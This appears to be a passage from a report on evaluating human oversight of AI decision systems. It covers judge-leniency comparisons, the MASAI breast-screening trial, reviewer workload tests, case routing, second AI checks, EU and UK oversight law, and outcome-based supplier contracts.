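When nobody can run an experiment, past decisions sometimes approximate one. For example, courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions a way of using such differences so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess every missing outcome.

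Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 commit a new crime, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 do. The evaluator has the AI pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and counts them as jailed. If 90 of those 200 committed new crimes, the other 90 offenders were among the remaining 700. The AI's choices would then have led to 90 people committing new crimes instead of the strict judge's 120, with the same number released. The evaluator doesn't need to know what jailed defendants would have done, because the lenient judge released all 700 people the AI would release, and their outcomes are known.

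The comparison fails if the two judges get different kinds of case. It also provides no evidence about the 100 people whom even the most lenient judge detained. Fair comparisons are harder to find in hiring, because managers usually fill different posts from different applicants.

When an outcome can never be observed, a second opinion from someone who takes more time may be the best evidence available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone sees how a patient would have recovered. It scores the model against real outcomes where they exist. For the other patients, it uses experts' judgements of what would have happened, which it treats as imperfect but still meaningful.

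Breast screening programmes can do such a re-review when a woman develops cancer between two screenings. Radiologists go back to her earlier scan and judge whether the cancer was visible. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists judged 37 of 119 such cancers (31%) in a Swiss programme to be potential misses. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two experienced radiologists sorted the earlier scans of 429 women in Sweden into three groups: no sign of cancer, minimal signs, and a miss. The middle group is sensible because many cases don't have a clear answer.

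Anyone who knows that a cancer appeared later can more easily see a shadow on the earlier scan. To limit this, an evaluator can mix in scans of women who stayed healthy and hide the outcome, the first decision and the AI's advice from the second reviewer. More time won't help if the file is wrong, as it was for the Minab school, so a useful re-review needs new information as well as a new reviewer.

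### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard breast screening, comes close to an ideal evaluation. It measured the work saved and, after two years, what the radiologists had missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the software scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists accordingly, and marked suspicious areas.

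*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers that appeared afterwards. ecancer gives the counts of these later cancers in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

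| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

A hospital that cared only about throughput would have needed only the second row, which shows the work saved. If the AI had been sending dangerous scans to one hurried reader, the row for cancers found between screenings would have shown the harm.

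In that row, the AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers per woman, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could, though only just. The trial therefore shows that halving the work did not cause a large rise in missed cancers. The result leans towards AI reducing them, as does the fact that fewer of the later cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48). But the trial does not show a reduction, although some news reports implied that it did.

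The trial also can't show whether finding more cancers helped the women. Counting both kinds, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The groups were alike at the start, so AI-supported reading probably found about 65 cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected for at least two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case the women were treated for nothing. Dangerous and harmless cancers alike raise the share found at screening. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses was designed to measure deaths or unneeded diagnoses.

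The result also doesn't necessarily apply elsewhere. According to ecancer, the researchers point out that they tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) adds that American clinics typically use one reader per scan, so they don't have the second reading that the AI saved in Sweden.

### Varying the load

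MASAI reduced the number of readings but did not test what happens if a hospital then gives each radiologist more scans to read per hour. Most evaluations also don't test the effect of a heavier workload. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked court requests against a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. A court might reasonably respond by giving each reviewer a third more cases, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate reviewers would be with that workload.

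The number of warnings an AI gives can distort even a well-run trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who responds less to warnings the more of them arrive. A trial that shows the AI's advice on half the cases also halves the number of warnings the judge sees, so it overstates how much the judge will respond once the AI covers every case. They simulated this with the Dane County data and found that a lower threshold, which produces more warnings, reduced the measured effect on the judge's decisions but made little difference to how often the simulated decisions were correct. They call for trials with several thresholds.

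Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, reach a similar conclusion about programmes in which staff help people on demand, such as phone support for tuberculosis patients in Kenya. If researchers enrol more patients without hiring more staff, patients wait longer and, beyond a certain point, the programme seems to work less well. A result therefore holds only for the trial's staffing level, which researchers should report.

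An evaluation could add a *varied-load test*, which randomly assigns some reviewers more candidates per hour than others and measures how many errors each group catches. The test should vary time and threshold separately to distinguish the effect of hurry from that of weaker candidates. The table uses the error-finding curve from the 300-hour example.

| Wrongful actions per 100 candidates | 18 minutes each | 3.6 minutes each |
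|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the strict threshold | 2 | 22 |
| Candidates from the loose threshold | 4 | 46 |

A before-and-after comparison would show only the rise from 2 to 46. The other two cells show that most of the rise comes from lack of time, so this organisation could keep the longer list if it hired enough reviewers. If reviewers found every error within two minutes, the two columns would be almost the same, and the organisation could safely raise the load.

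Two loads are not enough to find the point at which review starts to fail. Four or five would give a rough curve. With 140 seeded errors at each of four loads, the test would need 560 errors, and more if reviewers differ a lot in skill. Each reviewer should stay at one load for several weeks, because reviewers can keep rushing after their load drops. The evaluator would then plot the share of errors caught and the net benefit of the final decisions against candidates per hour.

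This would be fairly cheap for any organisation that already uses seeded cases, and it would supply evidence that experiments on reviewers have so far lacked. The organisation can avoid putting anyone at extra risk by comparing its normal load only with lighter ones in live work, and testing heavier loads on old cases whose answers it knows.

### When a wrong action can't be undone

Some of these designs can't be used for air strikes. No army may bomb a random building to find out what was inside, and randomly giving or withholding AI advice on live strikes would be an experiment on people who can't consent and may die from it. Comparing lenient and strict commanders doesn't require an experiment, but commanders face different enemies in different places, and evaluators may never learn what was inside the buildings that commanders chose not to strike.

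An evaluation can avoid most of this by randomising the checks instead of the action. Suppose reviewers have approved 1,000 targets, and a separate team with fresh imagery re-examines a random 200 before anyone strikes. If the team finds 4 mistakes, there are probably about 16 more among the other 800, and the commander must hold off striking those until someone has checked them too. The extra check can only protect people. Finding no mistakes in the 200 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 15 wrong targets in 1,000. If exactly one of the 1,000 were a school, the sample would miss it four times out of five, so the team would have to check every target to be sure of catching it.

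An army can also use exercises in which the organisers know which targets are real. The organisers can seed these with schools and hospitals, which would be dangerous in a live system because someone might act on a false entry. They can also raise the number of targets per reviewer until mistakes appear. For real operations, Wang and Baiocchi describe *silent deployment*, in which the software records its recommendations but nobody sees them at the time. Analysts can later compare them with what people decided and what came to light afterwards. After a strike, evaluators should ask whether the target was the right one, which ordinary battle damage assessment doesn't settle. They should also compare the military's records with those of outside groups that investigate civilian deaths.

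Evaluators can experiment more when the actions are less extreme, as long as any random departure from normal practice favours the person concerned. An insurer can pay a random sample of the claims it would have denied and track the patients' health. An employer can interview some of the applicants its software rejected, and a benefits agency can keep paying people while it audits them. A court could release some defendants it would normally detain, but only if the risk to other people is low, so it would learn least about the defendants it considers most dangerous.

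## Which rules and working practices keep human review effective?

If an organisation knows how many cases its reviewers can check properly, it can cap their workload at that number. This is easiest when it runs the system that selects the cases. A fraud team with time to check 1,000 claims can set the software's threshold so that it flags only 1,000, but the team will miss any fraudulent claims that score below the threshold. Patent offices, courts and journals have less control because outsiders decide how much to send them.

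### Why extra reviewers only buy time

Naito compares a load that grows by a fixed percentage each year with a staff that grows by a fixed number of people. Let *s* be today's capacity divided by today's load, *g* the yearly growth of the load, and *a* the number of reviewers added each year as a share of the original staff. Reviewers run out of time in the year *t* when

(1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *s* × (1 + *a* × *t*).

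The load grows exponentially and capacity grows linearly, so the load eventually overtakes capacity, however large *s* and *a* are. Suppose an office starts with twice the capacity it needs and its load grows by 30% a year. Without hiring, it has enough capacity for 2.6 years. If it adds 15% of its original staff every year, it has enough for 4.7 years. Doubling the staff once, with no later hiring, adds another 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the original 2.6 years.

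The conclusion depends on the load continuing to grow. It fails if capacity can grow by the same percentage, which better tools might achieve for a while. Naito notes that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that scientists who adopted language models wrote 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. But these are one-time jumps, and nobody knows whether they will turn into steady growth.

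### Capping the hours

Naito proposes a cap on reviewers' hours. An office might allow 100 hours of review a week, give each case the time it needs, and carry the remaining cases over to the next week. This keeps reviewers from having to rush, but applicants may wait a long time. If 120 hours of work arrive every week, the backlog reaches 1,040 hours after a year, or more than ten weeks of work.

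The office therefore also has to limit what enters the queue. Naito's design limits how many submissions each verified person may make and how large each one may be, with size scored by a formula from things anyone can count, such as claims, pages and references. Someone who exceeds either limit has to spend extra time to submit. In one version, the person waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's size to the limit, so a submission eight times the limit would take sixteen hours. Naito uses time because a rich company could pay almost any fee. The paper doesn't recommend this version, and includes it only to show that an institution can ration review without judging content.

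In Naito's simulation, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. That advantage mostly disappeared if applicants learned to get around the size score within about six years. All the inputs were assumptions, so the simulation doesn't show that the design works. A simple limit on submissions per person looked more robust, and never did worse than strengthening review alone as long as running it took no resources from review. But applicants can still put more into each submission. After the European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

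The main objections to making people wait are that it restricts access and delays decisions. Waiting is hardest for people who are disabled or live far away, while a company can hire others to wait. It also deters the wrong people when abuse is lucrative, since someone who expects to gain $10,000 from a submission and whose time is worth $30 an hour would wait up to 333 hours. Late decisions can also cause harm, and European law gives people a right to a court hearing within a reasonable time. Naito would set the legal date at filing, give urgent types of case their own queue and waive the wait for people in hardship.

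Naito's best reply is that overloaded offices already ration their attention by skimming files or trusting applicants with a good reputation. This is persuasive for journals and patents, but less so for courts and welfare benefits, where people have a right to a decision and the state can reasonably be expected to pay for enough reviewers.

Some institutions have adopted cruder limits. In 2026, arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, began limiting each person to two submissions a month. The social-science archive SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). A ban by topic is quick to apply but also excludes good papers.

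### Which cases deserve review

An organisation with limited hours should spend them where review is most likely to change the decision for the better. Let *q* be the chance that a candidate warrants action, and let a wrongful action do *w* times as much harm as a right one does good. A review that always found the truth would be worth

the smaller of *q* and *w* × (1 − *q*).

If the organisation would otherwise act, review can prevent a wrongful action, and its average value is *w* × (1 − *q*). If the organisation would otherwise do nothing, review can find a true case, and its average value is *q*. The table uses *w* = 9.

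| Chance that the candidate warrants action | Best choice without review | Value of a perfect review |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Act | 0.09 |
| 90% | Either | 0.90 |
| 50% | Do nothing | 0.50 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 0.10 |

Review is most valuable for cases where the organisation is closest to undecided, and least valuable for those at either end of the list. The order should also depend on how long each review takes. If the 90% case takes 18 minutes and the 50% case takes 5, reviewing the 50% case gives twice as much value per minute, so it should go first. With a *w* of 999, which may be more suitable for air strikes, reviewing the 99% case has a value of 0.99, so even the strongest candidates need a careful check.

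The ranking depends on how accurate its probabilities are. An organisation that never reviews cases rated 99% likely to warrant action can't discover if only 80% of them do, so it should keep some review hours for cases chosen at random.

### Sending each case to the right person

Reviewers also differ in what they are good at. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns which fraud alerts to send to which analyst and which to leave to software. It estimates each analyst's chance of getting each alert right, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more alerts than they can handle.

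Assigning alerts as a batch, rather than one at a time, matters because the best analyst can't take them all. Suppose Ana and Ben each take one of two alerts. Ana has a 95% chance of getting the first right and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben has 90% and 60%. If the system gives Ana the first alert because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the alerts raises the average to 1.80.

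Most earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every training case, which few companies have. This method needs only one analyst's decision per case. Alves and colleagues tested it on artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. The nine analysts were also simulated, and they didn't learn or get tired. The system learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst.

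The table shows one of six scenarios, in which a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as wrongly rejecting an honest applicant.

| Who decides the alerts | Cost of errors per 100 alerts (one missed fraud = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and the bank rejects them all | 4.79 |
| Software alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and software, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Best available decision-maker for each alert in turn | 3.63 |
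| Whole batch assigned together | 3.4 |

The new method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across the scenarios. It was no better than random assignment in one scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrong rejection and the system couldn't predict which analysts would be right. Nobody has shown that the gain would hold with real analysts. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

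The method could also be unfair to staff. If the best analyst gets all the hardest alerts, her error rate may become higher than a weaker colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and comparing analysts on those.

### Letting software refer the hard cases

Another option is to let software decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested a version of this on 15 public datasets, including card fraud, loan defaults and medical diagnoses. For each case, the software lists the answers it can't rule out. It decides the case if only "yes" or only "no" is left, and sends it to a person if both or neither are left.

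The software sets its limits from past cases so that the list contains the right answer 90% of the time. With a single limit for all cases, it could reach 90% overall, but its list contained the right answer for only 30.5% of the rare cases that mattered. Setting separate limits for the rare and common cases raised this to 92.2%.

Referral requires a lot of human review. The basic version with separate limits referred 38.3% of cases to people, and the version designed to reduce costs referred 71.9%. If 1,000 cases arrived each day and each review took 18 minutes, the two versions would need about 14 and 27 full-time reviewers. Singh and colleagues report that referral reduced the total cost by 38.6% compared with the best fixed threshold when a review cost half as much as a false positive. But the paper gives two different costs for that threshold, 0.340 and 0.510 per case, so the size of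 the saving is uncertain.

The saving also requires reviewers to be wrong less than 18% of the time. Singh and colleagues assume that reviewers' error rate stays the same however many cases they get, but acknowledge that tired reviewers would make more mistakes. In the 300-hour example, the hurried team decided 46% of its cases wrongly. If the queue gets too long, Singh and colleagues propose letting the software decide more cases and accepting more of its errors. They give the formula for when this becomes necessary but don't test it.

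### When a second AI check helps

A second AI system could remove weak candidates before anyone reads them. If it checks the 5,000 candidates from the loose threshold and wrongly removes 5% of the true ones, the benefit depends on how many false positives it also removes.

| | No second check | Catches 80% of false positives | Catches 20% of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates left for reviewers | 5,000 | 1,638 | 4,128 |
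| Minutes for each | 3.6 | 11 | 4.4 |
| Right actions | 850 | 808 | 808 |
| Wrongful actions | 2,280 | 130 | 1,600 |

A good second check prevents about 2,150 wrongful actions, but also 42 right ones. It helps partly by removing errors and partly by tripling the time available for the remaining candidates.

A second system that catches 80% of harmless cases in a general test could catch only 20% of the harmless cases that the first system got wrong, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

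Even the weak check in the last column helps if reviewers use the time it saves. But if they are reassured by two approvals and spend only two minutes on each candidate, they will take about 2,380 wrongful actions, more than with no second check.

A buyer should therefore test a second system on the first one's known mistakes. The second system will probably catch more of them if it uses different information from the first. A second model reading the same old database would have approved the school in Minab as a target, while one that compared the entry with a recent photograph might have caught the error. Central Command's new alerts for inconsistent intelligence follow this approach.

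Naito objects that if a person is responsible for the result, someone must check the checker too, so the work returns to people. This is right in principle, but people need to check only a sample. In the middle column, the second system removes 3,362 candidates, including 42 true ones. Reviewers who read a random 300 of those removed would typically find about four true cases, enough to notice that the system was discarding them.

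### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruiting staff and deciding who gets public benefits. Military systems are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

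The article sets a number only for software that identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The article sets no minimum time per case, no limit on workload and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Another article requires providers to declare how accurate their software is, but that figure describes the software's output before human review.

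The organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A regulator could read this support as including enough time. But the article's next paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, preserves the organisation's freedom to arrange its own resources.

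None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law amending the AI Act came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

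The missing standards could still define effective oversight in measurable terms, for example by requiring tests with seeded cases, but this won't be easy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set clear standards even for judging whether an overseer recognises automation bias.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person concerned must be told about it and be able to challenge it and get a human to intervene. The act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, but anyone judging whether involvement meets that standard must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means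 using personal data to predict someone's behaviour or characteristics. Ministers can also set out in regulations what does or doesn't count.

The British act sets no standards for time, workload or outcomes either. A signature after 1.2 seconds would surely fail the test, but a review of three or four minutes might pass, even if reviewers missed half of the errors. The act also gives organisations a reason to claim that their review is meaningful, because the special safeguards for automated decisions then don't apply.

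### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it. The policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because a human reviewer seems to solve the problem. If something goes wrong, officials and suppliers can blame the reviewer.

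Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, which would need democratic approval. Amsterdam's welfare pilot came close to the first step, and the city dropped a system that a rule requiring human review would have allowed.

The record of Michigan's unemployment agency supports Green's argument, since 44% of its fraud findings were wrong even with some human involvement. But 85% were wrong when no person was involved, so weak oversight may still have been better than none. The critical-care physicians who improved on poor AI advice are a stronger counterexample to Green's argument.

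Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that a person may be involved to take responsibility, treat someone with dignity or slow a process down, as well as to correct errors. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and regulate the person and the machine as one system. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, would keep human oversight but design it so that others check the overseers' work, since overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives.

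These replies are compatible with most of Green's argument. A human may be valuable for reasons other than accuracy, but an agency that promises accuracy should still have to test that claim. The harder objection is that a small council can't run a large trial for every tool, and an old process without AI may be worse than an untested new one. Testing a tool jointly on old cases with known answers would cost councils much less than running separate trials.

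### Paying suppliers for confirmed outcomes

A contract can also affect how many candidates reach reviewers. Suppose a supplier can choose between the strict and loose thresholds in the 300-hour example.

| What the supplier earns | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per candidate | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $50 per right action | $30,000 | $42,500 |
| $50 per right action, minus $50 per wrongful action | $29,000 | −$71,500 |

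Paying only for right actions is not enough, because the supplier still earns more from the loose threshold and loses nothing for the 2,280 wrongful actions. With the penalty, the supplier earns more from the stricter threshold.

Somebody has to establish which actions were wrongful. A reviewer's approval doesn't prove that an action was right, and a supplier paid for approvals would want reviewers to be quick and trusting. Appeals are better evidence but still incomplete, so Medicare's WISeR contractors can profit from a wrong denial that nobody overturns. An independent audit of a random sample would avoid both problems. The buyer could pay according to the error rate in the sample, though if the sample were small, the supplier's pay would depend partly on luck.

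Paying for outcomes has worked reasonably well in at least one large programme. Medicare pays private auditors a share of the improper payments they recover from hospitals and takes the fee back if a hospital wins its appeal. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, found that each dollar Medicare spent on these audits saved $24 to $29, mostly because hospitals provided less unnecessary care afterwards. She found no evidence that patients' health suffered, although hospitals' administrative costs rose.

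Suppliers can also game confirmed outcomes. If the penalty for wrong recommendations is heavy enough, a supplier would propose only the most obvious cases and leave the difficult ones unfound. The buyer can discourage this by also auditing unflagged cases and deducting for each estimated miss. Suppliers can also game the timing of their reports. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that American job-training agencies chose when to report trainees' results so as to earn more, and that this made the training less effective.

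Suppliers may also refuse penalties for errors that the buyer's hurried reviewers should have caught. A contract could therefore cap the number of candidates per reviewer hour. Long delays are harder to handle, since a small company can't wait two years to be paid while a hospital counts missed cancers. The buyer could pay most of the price at once and hold back the rest until the results are known.

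In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed fee with no bonus works best when outcomes are very hard to verify. For example, an army should pay the same price for targeting software no matter how many targets the software proposes, and should test it in exercises before buying it.
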